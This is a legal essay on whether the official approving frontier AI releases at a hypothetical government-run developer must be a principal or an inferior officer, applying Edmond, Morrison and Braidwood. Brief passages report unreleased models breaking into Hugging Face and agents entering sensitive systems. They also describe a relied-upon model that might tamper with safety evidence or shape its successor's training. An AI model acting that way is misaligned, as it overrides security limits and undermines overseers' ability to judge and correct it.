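# Who May Give Final Approval to Frontier AI Models at a Government-Run Developer: Principal and Inferior Officers

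## The Appointments Clause and the idea of a government-run AI developer

The Appointments Clause of the United States Constitution, in Article II, section 2, clause 2, governs how federal officials are appointed. The President must nominate the highest officials and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress may let the President or the head of a department appoint lower officials alone. If the United States took over a company that builds frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), someone inside it would have to approve each new model, and the Clause would determine how that person must be appointed.

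Suppose Congress has taken over the company and made it a federal agency inside a Cabinet department. A Senate-confirmed Administrator heads the agency and supervises a release director, whom the Cabinet secretary appointed by letter. The release director signs approvals for training runs, the long and costly computations that produce models, and for releases, which make finished models available outside the agency, either as a service or through publication of their weights (the numbers that make up a model). Some weeks after the director approves a release, intruders use the new model to break into a hospital's records. The hospital sues, challenging the director's authority to sign the approval rather than the director's judgment of the risk. Its lawyers argue that the approval was void because anyone with the power to release such a model holds an office that only the President can fill,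 with the Senate's consent, and the Senate never voted on this director.

The hospital would also have to prove other things, including that the release caused the break-in. But suits like this are common enough. Braidwood, a plaintiff in the Supreme Court case *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), was a health and wellness center with about 70 employees. It wanted to leave certain drugs out of its health plan, so it challenged the appointment of the 16 volunteer experts on the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations made coverage compulsory. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints them. Braidwood won in two lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court, six votes to three. No court has ruled on an official like the release director, since no such agency exists. Any answer to the hospital must therefore be argued from cases about health experts, military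 judges and patent judges.

A win might help the hospital less than it hopes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* says that a court that finds a violation may order a new proceeding if the agency had taken a discrete enforcement action, or may ask whether it can sever (cut out) part of the statute so that the method of appointment fits the office. But nobody can recall weights that the agency has already published, which is a good reason to settle the appointment question before the first release.

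### Officers, principal and inferior

The Clause covers officers of the United States but not ordinary employees. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an officer is someone who holds a continuing federal office and exercises "significant authority" under federal law. The Task Force's members became officers in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most insurers to cover what it recommended. Before then, its advice was not binding. A release director with standing power to release frontier models on the government's behalf is almost certainly an officer too, and the serious dispute is over whether the director is a principal or inferior officer.

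Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates, and with the Senate's advice and consent appoints, ambassadors, justices of the Supreme Court and "all other Officers of the United States" whose offices Congress has established by law. But for "inferior Officers", Congress may pass a law that lets the President, a court or a department head make the appointment without the Senate. Lawyers call officers who fall outside this exception principal officers, though the Clause does not use that term.

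Senate confirmation therefore does not make an officer principal, because Congress may require it for an inferior office and often does. Where no statute gives the appointment to someone else, the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm, even for a minor post. So the secretary's letter appointing the release director is valid only if the office is inferior and a statute authorizes the secretary to fill it.

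The second condition is easy to forget, and it became the subject of an unexpected debate in *Braidwood*, which Berry and Brandt describe for the Cato Institute. The 1999 statute empowered the director of a health research agency to "convene" the Task Force but did not mention appointing anyone. The majority read "convene" to include "appoint", and found that a 1966 reorganization plan, which Congress ratified in 1984, transferred that power from the director to the Secretary. The Secretary had begun making the appointments personally only in June 2023, while the case was on appeal. A drafter can avoid this dispute with one sentence providing that the secretary shall appoint the release director.

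The secretary must then actually choose. The Congressional Research Service reads the cases as probably allowing subordinates or outsiders to vet candidates, so long as the appointing official makes the final decision, but says that handing over the choice entirely might violate the Clause. An agency that had recently been a private company would be somewhat tempted to make the choice itself, because it would have its own executives and its own views about who understands the models.

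On the first condition, *Edmond v. United States* (1997) describes inferior officers as those whose work Senate-confirmed officers direct and supervise at some level, and *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) depends on whether such a superior can review the subordinate's decisions. These tests leave room for argument, so the hospital's challenge would not be frivolous. According to an essay on *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* in the *Harvard Law Review*, the Court has struggled to say where the line between principal and inferior officers falls. In the essay's account, *Braidwood* clarified the test by looking at removal and reversal but left uncertain how the two interact.

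### Why there are two routes

Alexander Hamilton defended the joint method in the *Federalist*, the essays that urged New York to ratify the Constitution. In No. 76 he argued that one person will choose more carefully than an assembly, because the whole responsibility falls on that person, and that the need for Senate approval will discourage the President from nominating favorites and relatives. No. 77 adds that the public can hold the President responsible for a bad nomination, the Senate for rejecting a good one, and both if a bad nominee is confirmed.

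A government cannot fill every office through Senate confirmation. On September 15, 1787, one of the last days of the Constitutional Convention, the delegates added a way to appoint inferior officers without it. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Germaine* (1879) that confirming everyone would prove inconvenient as offices multiplied and sudden removals became necessary. In *Braidwood*, the Court noted that confirmation can be lengthy and that an empty office hinders the President in carrying out the laws.

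The chain of command reconciles speed with accountability. Justice Antonin Scalia, whom the *Braidwood* majority quotes, thought it obvious that department heads could appoint their own subordinates because those subordinates would remain under the control of someone the Senate had approved. A voter angry about a release could still trace it to a confirmed officer. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the confirmed officer really controls the subordinate, so the hospital's best hope is to show that the release director is not under such control.

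Both purposes apply especially strongly to the release director. Few federal officials could approve anything as hard to undo as publishing a frontier model's weights, so a citizen might reasonably want the Senate to have questioned whoever does it. But if the post requires Senate confirmation, a vacancy could delay finished models for months while senators argue over unrelated matters. The Clause allows the quicker route, appointment without Senate confirmation, even for important work, provided that the officer is truly inferior.

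The term "head of department" excludes officials who run an office within a larger department. The Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Defense are heads of departments, and so is the Attorney General. *Germaine* concerned a surgeon whom the Commissioner of Pensions, a subordinate within the Department of the Interior, had engaged to examine people claiming pensions. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with extortion under a statute that applied only to officers of the United States. The Court held that the surgeon was not an officer, in part because the Commissioner was not a head of department and so could not have appointed one. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court accepted as a department any freestanding component of the executive branch that is not contained within another component. The Securities and Exchange Commission qualified,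 with its commissioners jointly as its head.

An AI agency's place in the government therefore affects who can appoint its release director. If Congress made the agency freestanding, the Administrator would be a head of department and could make the appointment. In the hospital's case, the agency sits inside a Cabinet department, so the Administrator lacks that power, whether or not the Senate confirmed them, and the appointment letter has to come from the secretary.

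### The argument over nationalizing AI developers

As of December 2026, the federal government runs no frontier AI developer, but it does own stakes in many companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, published by Lawfare in November, counts 40 of them. The purchases began in August 2025 with 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Klaassen regards these purchases as bids for control, unlike earlier bailouts, which were meant to rescue companies. The government may buy into AI developers next. President Trump talked in June 2026 of taking stakes in them on the public's behalf, and OpenAI has offered 5 percent of itself, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026).

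Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times that. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on June 18, would tax each AI company with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts by taking enough newly issued stock to give the public half the company. Under the bill, the President would appoint seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would vote the shares and name representatives to company boards. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

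The bill would let the President dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a limit that already looks doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the Supreme Court's decision in that case likely invalidates such limits for commissions that exercise executive power, and the government would probably say that this commission does.

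When Sanders first outlined the plan in a newspaper article, the law professor Ilya Somin objected that it was unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, Somin (2026) argues that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is confiscation, just as seizing half a house would be. Somin also fears what officials would do with that much control over a vital industry. The bill published two weeks later calls the transfer an excise tax, and a court would have to decide how much the label matters.

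Even if the Sanders bill became law and survived, it might not create a government-run developer for purposes of the Appointments Clause. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a free-speech case, the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A private company whose stock is half publicly owned meets neither condition. Its managers would probably remain private employees, and the Clause would not apply to them.

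Others favor full nationalization. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. When readers took this for a bailout, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute giving the President powers over industry. Giving the owners nothing runs into Somin's objection. Using the Act raises an appointments problem, since the Clause refers to offices "established by Law". An emergency order might put officials in charge of a laboratory before Congress had created a release director's office or authorized any secretary to fill it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a conditional case for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic,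 the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They complain that both companies began with promises to serve humanity and gave way to the market.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that a society discovers which ideas work through competition among firms, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up picking the firms and technical approaches themselves. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument is against having a release director at all, so it doesn't help in deciding how to appoint one if Congress disagrees with him.

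On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that mentions nationalization, but only as an option to study. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Among other tasks, the program would develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

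## Listing the decisions and finding which ones are final

The hospital's lawyers need to challenge only one approval, but a drafter has to consider them all, because an appointment that is sufficient for most of the release director's work may not be sufficient for every power that comes with it. Drafting therefore starts with a list of the decisions someone has to make during a model's life.

An official first starts a large training run, and later lets it continue past a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model that staff can test. The agency may then use the model for its own tasks, which is called internal deployment and can begin long before anyone outside hears of the model. Next, the agency may give access to selected outsiders, such as security researchers or the armed forces. It may release the model generally as a service, so that customers can send requests to it while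 it stays on the agency's computers. It may also publish the weights, which lets anyone keep a copy. An official withdraws the model at the end of its life, or sooner if something goes wrong.

For each of these decisions, the drafter should ask whether it commits the government to act, whether anyone above the signer has the legal power to undo it, and whether anyone can undo it in practice. A decision is final if it binds the executive branch and no higher executive officer has the legal power to undo it. The answer to the third question doesn't change whether a decision is final, but it shows how long a legal power to undo the decision would be useful.

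### How the developers decide now

The leading developers already have written procedures for most of these decisions, and a government that took over one of them would probably inherit its staff and practices.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews test results and proposed safeguards, then makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all the final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and how much remaining risk to accept. The chief executive may decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay a decision by withholding it. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still using the framework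 on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* its first model to reach Critical, the top risk level.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter procedure for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Shortly before, OpenAI had paused training of its newest models after reports that AI agents were getting into sensitive systems and behaving unexpectedly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic also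 delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve its security. Developers do decide whether to start or continue a run, so the inventory should list each decision separately.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and which plans for development or deployment may follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already create much of the risk.

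Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, whether or not it has a model to release. If it deploys an important model internally between reports, it must discuss in the next one whether that decision was reasonable. The Trust can also require a review by outside experts. Such reviews may embarrass the people who made the decision, but they don't reverse it. The board could presumably overrule or dismiss the chief executive under ordinary company law. But unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy doesn't expressly give the board power to reverse an approval.

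Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, requires approval from "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, that body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model externally. It must make the same finding before a high-risk internal deployment if the threshold concerns automated AI research or a model's ability to undermine human control. The governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", which presumably allow one decision-maker to overrule another. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that section as thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment.

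### Which posts would become the signing office

If Congress copied OpenAI's arrangement, the Administrator would sign the approvals in place of the chief executive. The hospital's complaint about the release director would then probably fail, because a Senate-confirmed officer would have made the decision. But OpenAI's chief executive may designate someone else, and a busy Administrator would be tempted to do the same. If the Administrator designated the release director, the director's post would become the signing office. Cabinet departments do not have boards, so Congress would have to give the board's power to reverse decisions to the Administrator or the secretary.

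Anthropic's arrangement would produce two signing offices. The Administrator would replace the chief executive, and the release director would do the work of the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both had to sign, the Administrator could stop anything the director approved but could not approve anything the director refused. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be harder to carry over. Where Anthropic needs the Trust's approval, the trustees would share in making a government decision, and the hospital could reasonably ask who had appointed them. A takeover statute should either end that role or turn it into a federal office.

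Google DeepMind's wording would be the worst for a federal agency to copy, because no court can check the appointment of an "appropriate governance function". Lawyers would have to find out whose approval had actually allowed the model's release, and they might find a committee of engineers whom no department secretary had appointed. An agency needs to name the office that gives approval, though a company may sensibly leave it unnamed so that it can move responsibility around as its staff changes.

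### Applying the questions

Suppose Congress lets the release director make all seven decisions and adds one sentence on supervision: "The Administrator may reverse any approval of a training run or release." This gives the Administrator a power of review, meaning legal authority to examine a subordinate's decision and reverse or block it. The power applies only to approvals of training runs and releases, though it may seem to cover everything that matters.

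| Decision | Does it commit the government to act? | May the Administrator undo it under this sentence? | Can anyone undo it in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Yes. It commits money and computing power. | Yes | Mostly. Staff can stop the run and delete the model, but the money is gone. |
| Continuing past a checkpoint | Yes, if the run must stop unless the director signs. If it continues by default, there may be no decision to review. | Doubtful. The run already has its approval. | Mostly. Staff can still stop the run. |
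| Internal deployment | Yes. The agency begins to rely on the model's work. | No | Partly. Staff can switch the model off, but its work may survive in other systems. |
| Access for selected users or the military | Yes | Probably for private users. Doubtful for the military, if "release" means release outside the government. | Usually, if the model stays on the agency's computers. Not reliably, if the user has a copy. |
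| General release as a service | Yes | Yes | Yes for future use. Past harm remains. |
| Publishing weights | Yes, permanently | Yes, but to any effect only before publication | No |
| Withdrawal | Yes. It ends a service on which others may rely. | No | Usually. Staff can switch the service back on. |

Under this sentence, the director has a strong claim to final authority over internal deployment and withdrawal, though perhaps nobody in Congress intended that. The Administrator could claim general authority to supervise the agency, and a court might well accept it. The hospital's lawyers would answer that Congress named two kinds of approval and left all other decisions to the director. Giving the Administrator power to reverse "any decision about training, using, offering or withdrawing a model" would avoid most of this dispute.

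If other agencies and thousands of companies run their work on a model, an official who can withdraw it without anyone else's approval has a great deal of power over them. Withdrawal may therefore need supervision, even though it is usually the cautious choice.

The table leaves out the decision about whether a model needs approval at all, which is also part of the developers' procedures. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises on deployments, but it makes the final determination when it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework. At Google DeepMind, a new version of a released model needs a full assessment only if someone finds that it has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. An official with this authority could classify a much stronger model as an update and allow its release under the old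 approval. A drafter should add these rulings to the inventory and make sure the Administrator can reverse them too.

### Why internal deployment belongs on the list

The strongest models may never be released to the public. Mills reports, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. People at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. If a government-run developer adopted that policy, nobody would sign a release for its most capable models, and the approval for internal use would be the most important one the agency gave. A statute that governed only the appointment of the person who signs releases would then miss the models that most worried Congress.

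Keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the danger, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Anthropic also describes a slower danger. An AI system that a developer relies on heavily might influence how the developer trains the next system, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether that system is safe. In the hospital's case, this would mean the release director approved the new model based partly on tests that an older model wrote and graded.

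Developers treat internal use separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The *Preparedness Framework* covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. A government-run developer that left internal deployment off its list of decisions would be less careful on this point than the company it replaced.

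No court has considered whether deciding to deploy a frontier model inside the agency is an exercise of significant authority, but it is safer to assume that it is. Government lawyers could object that choosing software for the agency's own staff is internal administration and involves no significant authority over anybody. This objection seems right for a model that drafts memos, but it is much less convincing for one that writes its successor's training code, or that could attack outside computers if the agency failed to contain it.

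Switching the model off may not undo the effects of its internal deployment either. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) for, such as producing data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. If the agency lacks such records, the Administrator can order the model out of use but cannot be sure of removing its influence.

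### Services and published weights

How far anyone can undo a decision depends mostly on who holds the model. OpenAI can stop models in its research jobs from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The agency has similar control if it offers its model as a service, because the model stays on computers that the agency runs or rents. The agency can close a customer's account, add a safeguard or shut the service down. If the director opens the service on Monday and the Administrator reverses the decision on Friday, the intruders lose access to the model that day. The hospital does not get its stolen records back, but the intruders can no longer use the service to attack other hospitals.

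Publishing the weights ends that control. People can copy the file, run the model on their own machines and pass it on. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may also let others remove any safeguards that the developer trained into the model or deployed with it. If the Administrator reverses this decision on Friday, staff can do little more than take down the agency's download page. Copies may already be on thousands of computers, many of them abroad, and the Administrator's legal power to reverse the decision can't recover them.

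This is awkward for a legal test based on supervision, because a single sentence in the statute gives the Administrator the same power over both decisions. The hospital would argue that a power the Administrator can use only when it is too late is not supervision. The government would reply that the Administrator had legal authority over the director throughout and could have used it before publication. Decided cases offer limited help because they involved decisions a superior could reverse long afterward, such as wrongly cancelling a patent or setting a rule about insurance coverage. The government's reply is reasonable if the Administrator knew that publication was coming and had time to stop it, but very weak if the director could publish minutes after signing. Congress could settle the matter with a hold period, a fixed delay between the director's approval and its taking effect.

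An approval to offer a model as a service should also never count as an approval to publish its weights. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new review, because the earlier reports may no longer apply. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its testers should also try retraining the model for harmful purposes, as outsiders will be able to do. A director who has seen only the tests for a service does not yet know what malicious users could do with the published model.

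### Recommendations that are really decisions

The word "recommend" is weak evidence that a decision isn't final, since the Task Force's recommendations in *Braidwood* were binding. A drafter who wants to keep the release director's office inferior therefore can't do so just by writing that the director "recommends" releases for the Administrator to sign.

Whether the director's recommendation is final depends on whether the Administrator can refuse it. If the statute provides that the Administrator "shall approve" each release that the director recommends, the Administrator must sign, so the recommendation is the final decision. The Senate-confirmed Director in *Arthrex* had a similar duty to issue a certificate carrying out whatever the patent judges had decided. Replacing "shall" with "may" would let the Administrator refuse. OpenAI's chief executive has even more freedom and can reject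 the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or act without one, so the group's recommendations on deployments are advisory.

A signature can also be nearly automatic when the law permits refusal only on narrow grounds. If the Administrator may refuse only because a test report is missing, the director still decides whether the model is safe enough. To make the final decision, the Administrator must be able to review the same evidence, disagree about the risk and refuse for that reason.

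Habitual approval is harder to assess. Suppose an Administrator is completely free to refuse recommendations but signs sixty in a row, each within an hour of receiving it. The hospital would say that the director made all sixty decisions, while the government would say that the Administrator made them quickly. The government has the better argument under the definition of a final decision, because a higher officer could have stopped any of the sixty, so the drafter's inventory should list them as reviewable. Where the statute compels the Administrator to sign, the inventory should list the decisions as unreviewable, even if the Administrator spends a month reading the file first.

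## Asking whether the official has a superior: Edmond v. United States

The finished inventory shows which of the release director's decisions someone higher up can undo. This matters because the Supreme Court held in *Edmond v. United States* that an officer's rank depends mainly on whether the officer has a superior. The officers in *Edmond* were two judges on the Coast Guard's appeals court.

### The two civilian judges

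The Coast Guard Court of Criminal Appeals hears appeals from courts-martial, the military's criminal trials, and a higher military court, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, can review its decisions. In the early 1990s, three of the Coast Guard court's five judges were serving officers and two, Joseph Baum and Alfred Bridgman, were civilians. The General Counsel of the Department of Transportation, which then included the Coast Guard, had assigned both civilians to the court. The General Counsel was also the Coast Guard's Judge Advocate General, its chief legal officer, but did not head a department and so could not appoint officers under the Appointments Clause. Baum, the chief judge, asked for a proper appointment, and on January 15, 1993, the Secretary of Transportation signed a memorandum adopting the assignments as the Secretary's own appointments.

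In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for a man whose appeal the two civilians had helped decide before the Secretary signed the memorandum.

According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, a court-martial convicted Jon Edmond, a member of the Coast Guard, of being an accessory after the fact to attempted sodomy, committing an indecent act and failing to keep enough money in the bank to cover three checks. His sentence included a year's confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The Coast Guard court upheld his conviction five months after the Secretary's memorandum. Edmond and five others then argued that the new appointments were void too.

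They first argued that no statute allowed the Secretary to appoint these judges. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a general law let the Secretary appoint the department's "officers and employees", which covered judges even though the law did not mention them. A Cabinet secretary with a similar general power could probably appoint a release director under it, although a statute that expressly authorizes the appointment would be safer. The Court then had to decide whether the judges were inferior officers.

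### Supervision with gaps in it

Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that "inferior" describes a relationship with a superior. If the framers had meant only officers of lower rank or smaller responsibilities, they might have written "lesser officer". Because the Clause exists to keep important appointments politically accountable, he defined inferior officers as those whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The First Congress used the words this way in 1789, when it called the Secretary of Foreign Affairs a principal officer and his chief clerk an inferior one.

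Two superiors shared supervision of the Coast Guard judges. The Judge Advocate General wrote the court's rules of procedure, helped set policy on reviewing courts-martial, and could remove a judge from the court without giving a reason. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces could reverse the judges' decisions. Scalia thought it significant that the judges therefore could not make a final decision for the United States unless other executive officers permitted it.

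Neither superior had full control. The Judge Advocate General could not reverse a decision, and the law forbade any attempt to influence a particular case, including by threatening to remove a judge. The higher court had to review death sentences and any case the Judge Advocate General sent to it, but could choose which other cases to hear. It did not reconsider the facts if some competent evidence supported each element of the crime.

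Edmond's lawyer, Alan Morrison, stressed these gaps. He told the Supreme Court at oral argument that the court directly above the Coast Guard judges took fewer than 4 percent of the cases it was free to refuse, which gave those judges "practical finality". All nine justices nevertheless voted to uphold the appointments.

This helps the government defend an Administrator who signs sixty recommendations in a row, because an official can be a superior without intervening often. But the comparison is imperfect. A convicted sailor had every reason to ask the higher court for review, and the Judge Advocate General could demand it. At the AI agency, the people with most reason to object to a release may not hear of it until the model is in use. A drafter who relies on *Edmond* should therefore consider who would bring a bad approval to the Administrator's attention.

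### The argument from importance

Many people will at first think that approving a frontier model is too important a job for an inferior officer. Edmond's side made the same argument about the judges. It had some force, because the judges reviewed the most serious sentences, including death, and decided constitutional claims. Unlike most appellate judges, they could also weigh the evidence for themselves and decide which witnesses to believe.

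The Court agreed that this was significant authority but held that it did not make the judges principal officers. Significant authority distinguishes officers from employees, so every inferior officer has it, and it can't also distinguish inferior officers from principal ones.

The hospital could reply that a military judge's mistake harms one defendant, while a release director's mistake could expose every hospital with an internet connection. That is a real difference, but *Edmond* sets no level of danger above which supervision stops being enough. The Court's concern was accountability, and if the Administrator can stop a release, then a confirmed officer is answerable for it, however dangerous the model is. The danger is a good reason to ensure that the Administrator's control is real, and it may also persuade Congress to require Senate confirmation of the director.

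The military system was strictest about death sentences, which nobody could reverse once they had been carried out. The higher court had to review every one, whether or not anyone asked. The Supreme Court did not rest its decision on that rule, but publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, and Congress could require the Administrator to review every approval to publish weights.

### What remains of Morrison's four factors

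Edmond's side also relied on an older approach, which came from the Supreme Court's *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Under a 1978 ethics law, a special court had appointed Alexia Morrison as independent counsel to investigate whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had given false testimony to Congress. Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion admitted that the line between the two kinds of officer was "far from clear" but gave four reasons for placing Morrison on the inferior side:

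- The Attorney General could remove her, though only for good cause.
- Her duties were limited to investigating and prosecuting certain crimes, and she had no authority to make policy.
- Her jurisdiction extended only to the matter that the special court had given her.
- Her office would end when she finished that task.

The four factors would mostly weigh against treating the release director as an inferior officer. The secretary can dismiss the director, which helps the government. But the office is permanent and covers every model the agency builds, and an official who decides how much risk the public should bear is arguably making policy. If courts still decided rank by these factors, the hospital would have a good case.

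Scalia, the only dissenter in *Morrison*, thought that "inferior" meant subordinate and that the independent counsel was subordinate to nobody. He thought the majority's factors did not test for this. Most principal officers in the executive branch serve at the President's pleasure, so he could not see how being harder to dismiss made the independent counsel inferior. He did not think a narrow field of work made her inferior either, since the ambassador to Luxembourg is a principal officer even though Luxembourg is small. If small jurisdictions made officers inferior, Congress could take away the President's choice of Attorney General by dividing the job among several minor officials.

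Nine years later, in *Edmond*, Scalia wrote for eight justices, including Rehnquist. The Court conceded that the Coast Guard judges' tenure and jurisdiction were not limited as the independent counsel's had been in *Morrison*, but it still found the judges to be inferior officers. An officer can therefore lack two of *Morrison*'s four factors and still be inferior. *Edmond* did not overrule *Morrison*, so a temporary official with one narrow task can still cite it. But in *Braidwood* the Court looked at supervision to determine whether the Task Force's members were inferior officers, and it quoted Scalia's *Morrison* dissent to explain why.

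Limited duties matter more when Congress wants to protect an officer from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Morrison* to the Bureau's head, partly because she had considerable policymaking authority, which the independent counsel had lacked. Congress might therefore find it difficult to protect a release director with broad discretion over risk, even if the director is an inferior officer.

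In *Edmond*, Justice David Souter alone wrote separately. He agreed that the judges were inferior officers but did not think that having a superior was always enough to make an officer inferior. His example was the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court and might well be a principal officer, even though by statute he assists the Attorney General. Scalia had said much the same in his *Morrison* dissent, where he called subordination necessary but not sufficient. Souter wanted courts to look closely at an officer's powers and duties and weigh the reasons on each side. He had done so for military judges in an earlier case and was satisfied that they were inferior officers.

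Souter's opinion probably gives the hospital its best chance to revive the argument from importance. Its lawyers could concede that the director has a superior but argue that the office is too powerful for that alone to make the director an inferior officer. They could add that Scalia qualified his account of the term with the words "generally speaking". I would not expect this argument to succeed, because no other justice joined Souter's opinion, but no later decision has made it frivolous.

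The definition could also change. Berry (2021) recounts in *U.S. v. Arthrex* that Justice Clarence Thomas endorsed *Edmond*'s test in 2017 but four years later called for the Court to re-examine it.

### The release director's superiors

Applying *Edmond* to the release director means finding out who sets the director's rules, who can dismiss or reassign the director, and who can reverse the director's decisions.

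The Administrator should set the rules. Suppose the agency will not publish the weights of any model that scores above a certain level on a test of its ability to break into computers. If the Administrator chooses the test and the level, and the director applies them to each model, the Administrator has more influence over results than the Judge Advocate General did, because the Judge Advocate General's rules mostly concerned procedure. If the statute lets the director alone write the standards, this part of the comparison goes against the government. The director would also look more like a policymaker, which would help the hospital under Souter's approach.

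The secretary can dismiss the director at will because the secretary appointed the director, and the power to appoint an officer includes the power to remove that officer unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. It shouldn't matter that the Administrator, rather than the secretary, sets the rules, because supervision of the Coast Guard judges was also divided between their superiors. Congress could let the Administrator reassign the director as well, much as the Judge Advocate General could take a judge off the court. It could even forbid both superiors to threaten the director over a pending approval, since the Coast Guard judges had that protection and were still inferior officers.

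Whether a superior can reverse the official depends on the decision. The sample sentence in the inventory covers the release that led to the hospital break-in, but not internal deployment or withdrawal. For those, the government would have to rely on the rules and the threat of dismissal.

Whoever can reverse the director must also belong to the executive branch. In *Edmond* the Court took care to establish that the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, despite its name, is part of that branch. Review by ordinary federal judges does not make an officer inferior, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Braidwood*. So the government can't answer the hospital's challenge by pointing out that the hospital was able to sue.

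*Edmond* also suggests that the Administrator could defer to the director on some facts, such as test results, though a drafter should be careful with such deference. The higher military court deferred on facts but could still correct legal errors, which are a large part of many criminal appeals. Disputes over a model, however, are mostly about what it can do and how likely it is to cause harm. An Administrator who had to accept the director's findings on both would have little left to review.

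### When only some of the controls exist

The Coast Guard judges worked under rules that a superior wrote, could lose their assignments at any time, and could have their decisions reversed. Because all these controls were present, the Court did not have to say which were essential.

If the director approves an internal deployment under the sample sentence, the secretary can dismiss the director the next morning, but the approval stands unless someone has the power to undo it. The government would quote *Edmond*'s description of removal as a powerful tool for control and argue that a director who can be dismissed at any time will listen to the secretary before deciding. The hospital would answer that this director, unlike the Coast Guard judges in *Edmond*, can make final decisions alone. In a *Braidwood* brief, the Manhattan Institute (2025) argued that the Court had never treated removability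 alone as enough to make an officer inferior. The Court did not settle the point, because it found that the Secretary could also block the Task Force's recommendations.

Congress might prefer the opposite arrangement. To help the director resist pressure to release a model early, it could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, while letting the Administrator reverse every approval. The Court did not decide in *Edmond* whether the power to reverse an official's decisions is enough supervision when the superior cannot easily remove that official. It came much closer to an answer in *Arthrex*, which involved patent judges whom the government could dismiss only for cause.

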